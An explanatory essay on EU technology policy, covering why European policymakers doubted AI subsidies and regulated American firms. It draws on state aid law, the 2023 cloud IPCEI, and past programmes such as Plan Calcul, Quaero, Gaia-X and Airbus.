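# Why European policymakers doubted AI subsidies and regulated American technology firms

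## Who makes technology policy in Europe

For years the European Union (EU) and its member states put little public money into artificial intelligence and used law to constrain large technology companies, most of them American. The EU has 27 member countries and about 450 million people. Its General Data Protection Regulation has governed the use of personal data since 2018. In 2022 it passed the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platform companies, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other online risks. It passed the AI Act in 2024.

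European policymakers' stance on AI spending has been changing since 2025. In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted a plan to expand Europe's computing capacity for AI. On 3 June 2026 it proposed a package of laws and strategies for chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software to promote "technological sovereignty", the aim that Europe should control, or be able to replace, the technology it depends on. The Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) describes this as "a major shift in the EU's approach to technology". Headline figures such as €200 billion for data centres by 2036 are mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to mobilise, according to *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) by the digital-policy group Open Future.

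Here "Europe" means the EU and its members. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and makes its own technology policy, so it appears only as an occasional comparison.

### Money, purchasing and rules

Governments can pay firms, buy from them or make rules for them. A subsidy is money, or a benefit such as a tax break or cheap loan, that a government gives a firm without receiving a product of equal value in return. EU law classes selective subsidies as state aid and bans them unless an exemption applies. Procurement is government buying, as when a ministry pays for software or cloud storage for its own use. Regulation sets out what firms must or must not do, and it costs the treasury very little because the firms pay to comply.

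Procurement can be hard to distinguish from subsidy. In July 2026 the Commission opened a tender for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres where the EU and national governments plan to buy computing time from private consortia. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, the public contribution will be up to €10 billion and should attract another €20 billion in private investment. Governments are buying on this scale partly so that the centres get built at all, so the purchase would work much like a subsidy.

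Regulation and procurement also serve different purposes, as the European Commission acknowledged in its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), one of two laws it proposed that June. The proposal explains why existing law would not increase the use of European cloud services. The Digital Markets Act governs how particular companies behave, and the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, but neither gives public authorities a reason to choose a European supplier. The new law would do so by setting purchasing criteria and requiring governments to assess the risks of relying on foreign clouds.

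Rules also differ in when they take effect. Under traditional competition law, officials investigate a dominant company's conduct and must show that it was an abuse before they can impose a fine or order a change. Other rules apply before anyone has shown harm. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission designates a very large platform company as a "gatekeeper", and the company must then follow a fixed list of duties whether or not it has ever mistreated a rival. Lawyers call the first approach *ex post* and the second *ex ante*.

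Cloud computing illustrates the advance approach at an early stage. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened three market investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. Two concern whether a particular provider is an important enough gateway between businesses and their customers to count as a gatekeeper. The Commission can designate a provider as one without finding any wrongdoing. The third concerns whether the Act's duties suit the cloud business. The Commission had not yet designated any cloud provider when it proposed its cloud law in June 2026.

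In *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Emily Benson argues that the EU follows the precautionary principle, while Americans deploy first and regulate later if harm appears. Under that principle, a technology should be shown to be safe before the public uses it. Her contrast describes the difference in temperament fairly but overstates the difference in law. For many years before the Digital Markets Act, the Commission brought competition cases against American companies after the conduct had taken place, and developers can sell most AI systems in the EU without prior approval.

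### Who decides

The European Commission sits in Brussels and has one member from each EU country. Its president is Ursula von der Leyen, and Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president, leads its technology policy. The Commission upholds the EU treaties, manages the Union's daily business and, with few exceptions, is the only body that can propose EU laws. In competition cases, it also opens investigations, decides the outcome and sets the fines. Companies can appeal its decisions to the EU's courts in Luxembourg. The Commission supervises the largest online platforms directly, but national data protection authorities do most of the enforcement of privacy law.

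Two other bodies turn a proposal into law. The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from the national governments. The European Parliament has 720 members, elected every five years, most recently in June 2024. According to the European Parliament's *What do the EU institutions do?*, the two share the power to amend and adopt laws and to decide the EU's budget. On most technology laws the Council votes by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so a few large countries can block a law but a single country cannot.

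The legislative process is slow. The Commission published its cloud and AI proposal on 3 June 2026, and ministers and members of Parliament now have to agree on amendments and a final text. In *EU Tech Package Unveiled* (2026), lawyers at the firm Akin expected adoption in 2027. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress in mid-November. It also describes an early dispute in which several European groups support the proposal, while other groups, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

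How much the EU institutions can do depends on the subject. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) gives the EU exclusive power over the customs union and the competition rules that its internal market needs (Article 3). The EU shares power with its members over the internal market itself and consumer protection (Article 4). The Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and much of the AI Act rest on the internal-market power. On industry, which comes under Article 6, the EU may only support, coordinate or supplement what national governments do, and it may not use that power to harmonise their laws.

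This division makes it easier for the Commission to discipline companies than to build them up. It can discipline them with a power that belongs to the EU alone, but to build them up it needs national governments to agree and, for the most part, to pay. National governments raise and spend nearly all the public money in Europe, and even for the gigafactories, member states have to match what the EU puts in. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French think tank, went further in *For a reform of the European Competition law*, writing that in Europe competition law takes precedence over every other approach to industrial policy. The foundation was criticizing the rules and wanted them changed, but the treaty's allocation of powers gives its claim some support.

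Brussels has less power over technology policy that involves national security, because member states remain responsible for security. Benson gives this as one reason the EU has no equivalent of the American programme that can restrict imports of internet-connected devices on security grounds.

### How far Europe depends on foreign technology

European rules for technology companies fall mostly on foreign firms, in large part because Europeans buy most of their digital technology from them. The European Commission said in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) that the EU relies on outside providers for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. It cited a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, and its own 2025 review of digital policy.

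The figure is rough. A single percentage has to cover chips, office software and patents, and people restate it in ways that do not mean the same thing. Blancato writes in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief*, for Harvard's Belfer Center, that Europe *imports* over 80 percent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States. Relying on a foreign company is different from importing, since an American company can serve German customers from a subsidiary in Dublin, and statisticians then record the sale as trade within the EU. Official statistics show the EU with a surplus in digital trade, but researchers at CASSIS (2026), a centre at the University of Bonn, calculated that without the American companies in Ireland, the surplus becomes a deficit of more than $350 billion over 2022 to 2024.

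In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, which accompanied the June 2026 package, Virkkunen called Europe's dependence "the result of decades of decisions", among them "Borrowing more than building". Countries outside the EU are similarly dependent, which complicates her account. Mayer and Lu (2022), in *Digital Autonomy?*, scored 23 countries from 0 (no reliance on foreign digital technology) to 1 (complete reliance), using 2019 data on trade, patents and the market shares of products such as browsers, search engines and phone operating systems. Nineteen scored 0.8 or higher, including Germany (0.82), France (0.84), the United Kingdom (0.82), Canada (0.84) and Japan (0.80). The other four were Israel (0.76), South Korea (0.66), China (0.58) and the United States (0.47).

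High dependence was therefore normal for a rich country in 2019, and European policy cannot fully explain it. The scores are not directly comparable to the Commission's 80 percent because they treat each country separately, so a German firm that buys French software adds to Germany's dependence even though the money stays inside the EU. Mayer and Lu also found that European countries had fallen further behind the United States, China and South Korea over the preceding decade, which fits Virkkunen's complaint better than the levels do.

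Cloud computing means renting processing power, storage or software over the internet. Developers of large AI models depend on it because few of them own enough machines for training. *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group, values the European market at €61 billion in 2024, six times its size in 2017. European providers more than tripled their revenue over those years, but their share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known in the industry as hyperscalers because of their size, together hold 70 percent. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 percent each.

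Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, attributed the result to scale. American providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which he called "an impossible hill to climb" for a challenger. The Commission repeats Synergy's shares as figures for the EU, although Synergy's Europe includes the United Kingdom, one of its two largest markets. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) gave a slightly lower estimate for the EU alone, with three American companies at 65 percent. The difference between 65 and 70 percent matters little to the argument.

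The European Commission's main worry about these market shares is legal and political control. In its cloud proposal, it warned that foreign laws can oblige the big providers to hand over data, and that a decision in another country could interrupt a service that European hospitals or ministries rely on.

Europe is further behind in making AI models than in selling cloud services. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counted the notable models released in 2025. American institutions produced 50, including 19 from OpenAI, while Chinese institutions produced 30 and South Korean ones five. Europe produced two, one French and one British, so only one came from the EU.

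The count depends on a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. A different list would surely include more European models, but it would be very unlikely to close a gap of 50 to 1.

The comparison is more mixed for hardware. The EU makes only about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors, by the European Commission's estimate, but the United States also depends on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, which fabricates almost all leading AI chips. Stanford HAI counted 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The gap is smaller when measured by capacity against Europe as a whole. The United States has about twice as much, according to the European Parliamentary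 Research Service, and the two economies are of comparable size.

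## How EU law limits subsidies

A European government that wanted to narrow these gaps with public money would have to follow the EU's rules on state aid. The ban on state aid goes back to the 1957 Treaty of Rome, whose six signatories were abolishing tariffs on each other's goods and did not want governments to protect their firms with subsidies instead.

A 2023 cloud computing project illustrates how the rules work. France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain wanted to give about €1.2 billion to 19 companies, including SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Telefónica. The companies would develop software, much of it open source, to connect the data centres of different cloud providers with small computers close to users. Customers could then spread their work across several providers, which the closed systems of the big cloud companies make difficult.

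### The ban and its four conditions

Article 107(1) of the EU treaty bans support that meets four conditions at once. According to EUR-Lex's *Notion of State aid*, the support comes from the state or state resources, gives certain firms a selective advantage, distorts or threatens to distort competition, and affects trade between EU countries.

The EU courts and the Commission read all four conditions broadly. State resources include the money of regions and cities. A firm has an advantage whenever the state improves its finances on terms that differ from normal market conditions, so a tax break or a cheap loan counts as much as a grant. A government that pays the market price for something it needs gives no advantage. This matters legally for the AI gigafactories (at least seven are now expected, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform), because the EU and national governments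 plan to buy computing time from them. A measure open to every firm in the country on equal terms is not selective. For the last two conditions, the Commission only has to show that the aid could have an effect, not that it has had one.

The European Commission's decision on the cloud project, *Important Project of Common European Interest on Next Generation Cloud Infrastructure* (2023), applies this test in only four short paragraphs. The grants came from national budgets, would go only to the 19 chosen companies, and relieved them of costs they would normally bear themselves. Because cloud services cross borders, the grants could distort competition and trade. Almost any large grant to a technology company would meet the test as easily.

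### Notifying and waiting

Under Article 108(3), a government must notify the Commission of planned aid and may not pay it until the Commission has decided. If a government pays aid unlawfully and the Commission finds it incompatible with the treaty, the company must repay it with interest. The seven governments promised to withhold their cloud grants from any company that had not yet repaid such aid.

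Preparing a subsidy for approval can take much longer than the formal review. All 27 member states signed a declaration on a European cloud in October 2020, and governments began selecting companies in 2021. The seven governments sent the Commission draft plans in April and May 2022, and the Commission then asked for further information until November 2023. The governments formally notified the aid between 18 and 24 October 2023, and the Commission approved it on 5 December. The formal stage took less than seven weeks of a process that lasted more than three years, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about two years into that process.

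Governments can skip notification if their aid fits the General Block Exemption Regulation, which lists types of aid that the Commission accepts in advance, with conditions and limits on the amounts. In 2024 they used it for 3,187 new measures and €60.1 billion of aid, according to Lexxion's *The 2025 Edition of the State Aid Scoreboard* (2026). The regulation covered 39 percent of all aid outside crisis schemes and 85 percent of aid for research and innovation. In the cloud project, more than 90 smaller partners could seek aid under it. The European Commission's *Commission approves up to €1.2 billion of State aid* (2023) puts the ceiling for related projects of this kind at €50 million. Public support for research organisations often does not count as aid.

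A government could therefore fund AI research at a university, or a modest project at a start-up, with little trouble from Brussels. Putting hundreds of millions into a commercial AI company was much harder. Phedon Nicolaides, the professor of state aid law who wrote Lexxion's analysis, calls notification difficult and time-consuming. A government that departs from the Commission's published guidelines also enters what he calls a "grey area", where it cannot easily predict the Commission's decision. He thinks this is why governments seldom try new kinds of aid, even though the treaty would allow it.

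### How the Commission decides

Article 107(3) lets the Commission approve aid that the general ban would otherwise prohibit. Point (c) covers aid that develops an economic activity without harming trade too much, and most of the Commission's guidelines are based on it. Point (b) covers "important projects of common European interest" (IPCEIs), in which several countries fund companies under a common plan. The cloud project was the seventh IPCEI to combine many companies' work in one programme.

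To use point (b), the governments had to show that the market would not produce the software on its own. They argued that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had little reason to create an open standard, because customers who can leave easily are less profitable. Smaller European providers would gain from a standard only if many of them invested at the same time, and much of the benefit of each provider's investment would go to others, because anyone can use open-source code. The Commission accepted this reasoning.

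The aid also had to be necessary. The Commission checked board papers and other internal documents for evidence that without it the companies would have done nothing, or something smaller or later. Some companies said they had a profitable alternative, which could have justified more aid. The Commission found too little support for these claims in their internal documents and left the alternatives out of its calculation.

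The amount of aid depends on a project's "funding gap". Officials estimate the project's income and costs over its life and discount both at the company's cost of capital, the return that its investors and lenders require. If the discounted costs exceed the discounted income, the difference is the funding gap. The aid, discounted at the same rate, may not exceed this gap, and the undiscounted aid may not exceed the costs that the rules allow governments to support.

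SAP, the German software company, had €353.6 million of such costs and a funding gap of €275.9 million. Germany could give it €329.9 million, which after discounting exactly equalled the gap, so SAP could expect to earn its cost of capital and no more. This method gives companies a reason to make pessimistic forecasts. As a safeguard, companies receiving more than €50 million must repay up to 75 percent of any surplus above their cost of capital. This rule applied to nine of the 19 projects and more than 85 percent of the money.

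Finally, the Commission weighed the benefits against the damage to competition. It noted that the American hyperscalers dominated the European cloud market, and that few of the subsidised companies would reach one percent of their market segments. The companies' weakness made the aid easier to approve.

The money could still pay only for research, development and "first industrial deployment", meaning testing in realistic conditions, and not for mass production or commercial activity. The Commission viewed the project more favourably because the grants would add no computing capacity for commercial use. The spending runs until 2031, and the Commission expects the first result, an open-source reference design, around the end of 2027. Every quarter, the American providers invest roughly eight times as much in Europe as the total aid.

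### The subsidy race

The economic case for strict control is that governments otherwise bid against each other for the same investment. Suppose a company has decided to build a data centre in either Country A or Country B, and the two sites suit it equally well. Each government values the jobs and tax revenue at €100 million. If neither offers aid, the company picks one of them and that country gains €100 million. But A could win by offering €10 million and still be €90 million better off, and B then has the same reason to offer €20 million. The bidding stops only near €100 million. Europe still gets one data centre, but the host has given away nearly all its expected gain to a company that would have built it without aid.

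The result can be worse if one government is richer. Suppose running the data centre is €20 million cheaper in A, but A can afford only €50 million of aid. A's best offer is worth €70 million to the company, so B wins by paying slightly more than that. The data centre ends up on the more expensive site because B has more money. Zach Meyers raised this objection in the Centre for European Reform's *EU subsidy race is on*, arguing that relaxed aid rules favour countries with low public debt, such as Germany, and draw investment to the largest subsidy instead of the most efficient location.

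In the first case, both governments would be better off accepting a ban on bidding. In the second, B gains almost €30 million by bidding, so it would lose from a ban. This gives countries with strong finances less reason to want strict rules.

The argument weakens if Country B is outside the EU. If A offers nothing and B offers €10 million, the EU loses a data centre worth €100 million to Europe, so any aid below €100 million that keeps it leaves Europe better off. This holds only if the company would really go elsewhere, and every company that wants aid has a reason to say it would. The threat is more believable for a chip factory, which can ship its products anywhere, than for a data centre that must be near its users to respond quickly.

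The Commission has accepted this reasoning for chips. Since 2022 it has judged aid for new chip factories directly under Article 107(3)(c), without the usual guidelines. The European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, lists subsidies outside the EU as one reason for this. When officials calculate the funding gap, they can compare the European factory with one the company would otherwise build abroad. The factory must also be the first of its kind in the EU. By late 2025 the Commission had approved up to €12.8 billion of aid in eight cases. The largest was €5 billion from Germany for a plant in Dresden that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is building with Bosch, Infineon and NXP.

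The race argument also weakens when a project benefits firms in other countries. Suppose a company would lose €60 million by writing open-source cloud software that is worth €30 million to its own country and €100 million to the rest of the EU. Its government would not pay €60 million for a benefit of €30 million, although the EU would gain €70 million overall. In such cases, governments acting alone would give too little aid. The IPCEI rules are meant for these cases, which is why they require companies to share their results. In the IPCEI cloud project, the companies had to license their software freely and open at least 20 percent of the capacity of their test facilities to others.

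### Vestager and the smaller states

Margrethe Vestager, a Danish politician who was the EU's competition commissioner from 2014 to 2024, was the most prominent defender of strict control. She thought it was misguided to answer foreign subsidies with subsidies at home and called this "risky for the integrity" of the single market, according to MLex's *Subsidy races 'unfair, costly and risky' to EU market, Vestager says*. On 1 February 2023, after consulting member states on looser rules, she summed up the view of most of them: "If we compete individually as Member States, we lose as a whole." The European consumer organisation BEUC quoted this approvingly in *EU must resist pressure to dilute State aid rules* (2023).

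Vestager was also sceptical of national champions, firms that governments favour to help them compete with foreign rivals. In 2019 the Commission blocked a merger of Siemens's and Alstom's train businesses that the German and French governments wanted. Hemmadi (2024), in *Margrethe Vestager on the future of AI*, asked her in September 2024 whether Europe and Canada needed champions to compete with the United States and China in fields such as AI. She agreed that they needed companies in these markets but was "more doubtful if you need to compete on size". She thought companies should compete on innovation and on reaching customers.

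Vestager wanted Europe to be able to produce essential technologies itself, and cited its dependence on Russian gas as a warning. Her approach to AI was to let small and medium-sized companies use the EU's public supercomputers. She also expected the AI Act to create a market, because European public authorities would buy AI systems they could trust. Her doubts about size are harder to defend in cloud computing, where the American companies' lead comes largely from how much they can invest.

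Several smaller countries shared her worry about subsidies. In January 2023 the finance ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland and Slovakia wrote to the Commission. BreakingNews.ie's *Ireland among countries warning European Commission against subsidy race with US* quotes their warning that far-reaching support "not justified by clear market failures" could start a dangerous race. The ministers wanted less red tape and easier access to private capital across borders.

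The ministers also opposed new EU funding. Governments had used only about €100 billion of the €390 billion in grants available from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, and the seven wanted them to spend the rest first. If Brussels limits national aid without new EU money to replace it, total spending across the EU falls.

### The French and German case

France and Germany wanted more freedom to give subsidies. The United States had passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, with about €400 billion of support, much of it tax breaks for green industry, and European governments feared that companies would move their investments there. France and Germany were in effect arguing that their rival in offering subsidies was now outside the EU. According to ION Analytics' *Vestager's response to US Inflation Reduction Act revives state aid debate* (2023), months of pressure from the two countries led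 Vestager to write to member states on 13 January 2023 with proposals for looser rules.

The two governments also argued for cloud computing as a matter of sovereignty. Their joint statement, *European Commission approves major European cloud project* (French Ministry of the Economy, 2023), presented the project as the next generation of "sovereign" infrastructure in line with European values.

They and the other five countries supported regulation, but they also told the Commission that rules alone could not do the job. Voluntary codes to help customers switch cloud providers had achieved little. A mandatory standard would take a long time to agree compared with the life of a cloud product, and the EU's new law on access to data had not yet had any effect. The Commission agreed that grants were the right instrument.

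Germany's position was less consistent than France's on one point. It wanted more room for national aid but joined the Netherlands and Belgium in opposing new joint EU borrowing, which would have helped poorer countries match German spending.

### Looser rules since 2014

The Commission had begun to loosen the rules before the pandemic. *State aid in the EU* (Bernasconi, Domingo Enrich and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the European Central Bank, traces the growth of aid to 2014, when the Commission widened the block exemptions. Aid had been stable at 0.5 to 0.8 percent of GDP since 2000, then almost doubled by 2019.

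The Commission then adopted a series of temporary frameworks, each setting out types of aid that it would approve quickly. The first came in 2020 for the pandemic, when aid peaked at €330 billion, and a second followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2023 the Commission turned the second into a Temporary Crisis and Transition Framework. Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager suggests a new 'Temporary Crisis and Transition Framework'* describes this change as partly an answer to the American act. In 2025 a Clean Industrial Deal framework replaced it and extended flexible rules until 2030.

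The latest framework, which the Commission adopted on 29 April 2026, covers the economic effects of the crisis in the Middle East. It was due to end in December, but the Commission has extended it to June 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU eases state aid rules until 2027* (2026) reported in November. By that month, the Commission had approved 36 measures with a total budget of more than €3.7 billion.

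The Commission is also replacing the block exemption regulation, which expires at the end of 2026, and published a draft in February. Teresa Ribera, Vestager's successor, promises that governments will be able to support industry "without having to wait for State aid approval" (De La Feld 2026, *EU Commission ready to relax state‑aid rules*).

These changes did not help all countries equally. The amounts that the Commission approves can differ widely from what companies receive, because governments notify it of budgets that they may never spend in full. Euronews (2023) reported how the €672 billion approved under the Ukraine framework by January 2023 was divided. Banque de France's *The boom in state aid* (2025) calculated what governments actually spent on all state aid over a longer period.

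| | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of aid approved under the Ukraine framework (Euronews) | 53% | 24% | over 7% |
| Share of all aid spent, 2000–2022 (Banque de France) | 34% | 19% | 9% |
| Rank in the EU by aid as a share of GDP, 2000–2022 (Banque de France) | 6th | 13th | 24th |

Critics of German subsidies usually cite the first row, which overstates Germany's lead. Table.Media's *Germany is the European champion for subsidies* (2024) puts its share of the aid paid out in 2022 at about a third. Only Hungary spent more that year relative to the size of its economy. By 2024 Germany was no longer among the top five on that measure. According to Lexxion, they were Hungary, Romania, France, Greece and Poland, while Ireland and the Netherlands were near the bottom. Bernasconi and colleagues found that countries with high debt spent less on aid than others until 2019, but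 the gap has since narrowed. Looser rules may therefore have favoured rich countries less than Meyers feared, at least after the worst of the pandemic.

Very little of this loosening concerned AI. The crisis frameworks mainly supported companies hit by high costs, and the later ones focused on clean industry. Governments spent €168 billion on state aid in 2024, of which €67 billion went to environmental protection and energy and €14 billion to research and innovation in all fields. The law made large grants to AI companies slow and uncertain, but governments willing to spend on this scale could have put more into AI through the routes already open to them. In its December 2025 note, the EU said that interested governments were designing two further IPCEIs, one for computing infrastructure and one for AI. Whether these projects go ahead depends on those governments' industrial priorities and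 budgets.

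## Failed computing programmes and small budgets

European governments had already subsidised computing where the law allowed it, and the results made many officials doubt that more money would help. France, Germany and their partners had paid for computers, search engines and cloud standards meant to compete with American ones, but none of these programmes produced a lasting rival.

### Plan Calcul and Unidata

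Charles de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to give France its own computer industry. The American company General Electric had recently taken control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, and the US government had held up exports of powerful computers that French scientists wanted for nuclear weapons research. The French government persuaded several industrial groups to merge their computer businesses into a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), and supported it with research contracts and government orders.

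According to Kuo (2022), in *Plan Calcul*, a history based on the programme's archives, ministers wanted to avoid an "arsenal system", in which the state finances a product, directs the business and then buys the output. The state ended up doing all three with CII. CII could count on ministries as customers, so it had less reason to learn what private firms wanted. Most large firms already used machines from IBM, the American market leader, and would have had to rewrite their software to switch.

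In 1973 CII joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in the Unidata alliance, which planned a common range of computers for a European market. The alliance lasted about two years. In *Checkup Time III*, a column for the German trade paper Computerwoche, Herb Grosch blamed its end on the world economic slump, the waning of Gaullism and Siemens's dominance of the alliance. In May 1975 the French government announced that CII would merge with Honeywell-Bull, the Paris subsidiary of the American company Honeywell.

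Michel Chauty (1975), in *Recherche scientifique, énergie atomique et informatique*, an opinion for the French Senate's economic affairs committee, set out the government's reasons for abandoning the European computer project for an American partner. Michel d'Ornano, the industry minister, thought CII would be the weaker partner in a full merger with Siemens and Philips. Officials also believed that a computer maker needed at least 10 percent of the world market to finance its development, particularly because customers usually rented machines instead of buying them. The government estimated that CII and Honeywell-Bull together would have 11 percent, counting Honeywell-Bull's customers as French, and that the whole European industry combined could not reach 10 percent.

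Chauty listed state payments for the merger totalling 2.34 billion francs: 125 million for Honeywell's shares, 1.2 billion in operating subsidies, 765 million to cover CII's accounts until the merger and 250 million to finish its large computers. The state also promised 4 billion francs of public orders. If public bodies ordered less than planned, the state would pay the company 55 percent of the shortfall to cover its fixed costs, so the company would lose little.

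Contemporaries disagreed about who had bought whom. Time magazine described an American takeover and called de Gaulle's ambition a "chimera", while Grosch wrote that CII had bought control of Honeywell-Bull. A French holding company owned 53 percent of the new firm, but the firm depended on Honeywell's patents and coordinated its products with Honeywell.

Chauty concluded that the government had wasted considerable sums and the skills of CII's staff. He thought that a computer company depended above all on its ability to sell, and that badly advised ministers had refused to see this. He still supported the new subsidies, because Honeywell-Bull had the worldwide sales network that CII lacked. The state nationalised the merged company in 1982 and was still rescuing its successor, Bull, in the early 2000s.

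The Plan Calcul did create one lasting institution, the public research institute now called Inria. Its researchers later led the development of scikit-learn, one of the most widely used machine-learning libraries. Public funding for the institute did more for French computing than public funding for the company it was meant to serve.

### Quaero and Theseus

In 2005 President Jacques Chirac of France and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder of Germany backed a search engine called Quaero (Latin for "I seek") as a European answer to Google. The French electronics company Thomson led a group of companies and research institutes. The French mainly wanted to search images, sound and video, while many of the Germans preferred to improve text search by teaching computers the meaning of words. Germany, by then under Angela Merkel, left at the end of 2006 and started its own programme, Theseus.

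Both programmes needed approval under EU state aid rules. The Commission cleared €120 million of German aid for Theseus in July 2007 and €99 million of French aid for Quaero in March 2008, almost three years after the French and German leaders announced it. Google spent about $2.1 billion on research and development in 2007 alone.

Theseus ended in 2012 and Quaero in 2013. They produced research on speech recognition, image search and the organisation of business data, but no search engine that the public used. The software maker Dassault Systèmes bought Exalead, a French search company in the Quaero group, in 2010, and Exalead's software became a tool for searching companies' internal data.

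A larger grant might not have changed this. A search engine improves as people use it, because their clicks show which results were useful. Google had hundreds of millions of users and a very profitable advertising business to pay for its machines. Quaero and Theseus funded laboratory work, which brought neither users nor advertisers. They were fairly ordinary research programmes, and they look like failures mainly because politicians had presented them as rivals to Google.

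### Gaia-X

Gaia-X began in 2019 as a German proposal for European cloud computing, and France joined in 2020. It is an association that writes common technical rules, so that customers can combine services from several providers and check who controls their data. It never owned a data centre, though many people had expected it to become a European equivalent of Amazon. Members' fees paid for the association, and governments paid mainly for pilot projects that used its rules.

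Francesco Bonfiglio, the former chief executive of Gaia-X, attributed its problems partly to its members' incompatible aims in an interview in *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (Kaltheuner, Saari and colleagues, 2024), a collection by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. Some members wanted a European hyperscaler, others wanted to lobby for limits on American providers, and others wanted a body that could set compulsory standards. He also said that the association could not make its rules binding, and that the Commission never defined digital sovereignty clearly enough to help.

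American companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, joined the association. Bonfiglio said competition rules required it to admit them, and he still thinks that was right. He blames lobbies inside and outside the association for weakening its requirements, and politicians for deciding how the industry should work instead of what it should achieve. If he could start again, he would set up a think tank to write the standard and a separate company, open to public and private investors, to sell services.

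Bonfiglio was defending his own record, and his market figures should be treated with caution. He said European providers' share fell from 26 percent to 10 percent between 2017 and 2020, a steeper fall than in Synergy's figures. In both sets of figures, most of the fall came before the association had done any work, so Gaia-X cannot have caused it. A fairer criticism is that the association did little to win back customers afterwards.

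Gaia-X has become a standard argument against public spending on AI. Bertin Martens (2024), in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, wrote that planners of public AI computing should have learned from its weak take-up. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington cites both Gaia-X and Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, as reasons for doubt. Galileo is a weaker example because, although it came late and over budget, it works and phones around the world use its signals.

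### What was different about Airbus

Advocates of industrial policy usually cite Airbus in response. France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to develop a wide-body airliner. The British government withdrew in 1969, but France and West Germany continued and set up Airbus the following year. Its first aircraft, the A300, entered service in 1974 and sold so badly that Airbus once went more than a year without an order. The governments kept funding it. Eastern Air Lines, an American carrier, tried four aircraft on very generous terms, then placed a large order in 1978. Airbus has delivered more airliners than Boeing every year since 2019.

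Governments financed much of the development with "launch aid", loans that Airbus repays from a levy on each aircraft it sells. If a model sells poorly, the governments lose part of their money. The World Trade Organization later ruled that the loans were subsidies because their terms were better than the market would have offered.

Airbus had time to recover from a slow start because an airliner design can sell for decades. The A320 entered service in 1988, and airlines still order its successors. A computer that arrived three years late, by contrast, was obsolete. Airlines also had good reasons to buy from a newcomer, since they wanted an alternative to Boeing and, after the oil crisis of 1973, valued an aircraft with two engines instead of three. An airline could add a few Airbuses to a fleet of Boeings, whereas a bank that left IBM had to convert its software.

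The governments were also pragmatic about foreign technology. The A300 flew with American engines because the aim was to sell aircraft rather than make every part in Europe. Airbus's partners built different sections of the same aircraft, so none of them could sell it alone. Unidata's parent companies, however, remained separate computer makers with their own customers, and France could leave once it found a better offer.

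Britain and France built Concorde, a supersonic airliner, in the same years as Airbus and with similar political support. It was an impressive aircraft, but only the two countries' own airlines ever flew it regularly. Airbus shows that subsidies can create a competitor when customers want the product and have time to adopt it. AI is more like the computer business, because new models and chips quickly replace old ones and customers depend on the surrounding software.

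### The regulatory state

The European Commission's small budget also helps explain the doubts about AI subsidies, because past failures alone do not always stop officials with money from repeating expensive mistakes. The EU's seven-year budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €1.2 trillion, or roughly 1 percent of the bloc's income, while national governments together spend nearly half of that income. About two-thirds of the EU budget goes to farming and poorer regions. National governments must agree unanimously on the spending limits, and the EU cannot normally borrow to cover a deficit.

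Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, argued in the 1990s that these limits explain why the EU makes so many rules. He called the EU a "regulatory state", in contrast to a state that taxes, spends and owns industries. Because firms pay the costs of complying, even a body with little money can govern through rules.

Suppose the EU wants online marketplaces to stop selling dangerous toys. Hiring inspectors to check the listings might cost €200 million a year, which would have to come out of spending on farmers, regions or research. A law requiring the marketplaces to check their own listings might cost the EU only the salaries of a hundred officials. The companies would spend the €200 million instead, and no finance minister would have to find it.

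Majone also explains why companies and governments ask for EU rules. Companies that sell across Europe often prefer one EU law to many national ones. Governments do not fully trust each other to enforce common standards against their own firms, so they hand the job to Brussels. The Commission gains influence that its budget could not give it. Because no budget records the cost to firms, officials have less reason to measure it. For example, the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) found that the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act gave no evidence of how attractive the proposed rules would make the EU to AI investors.

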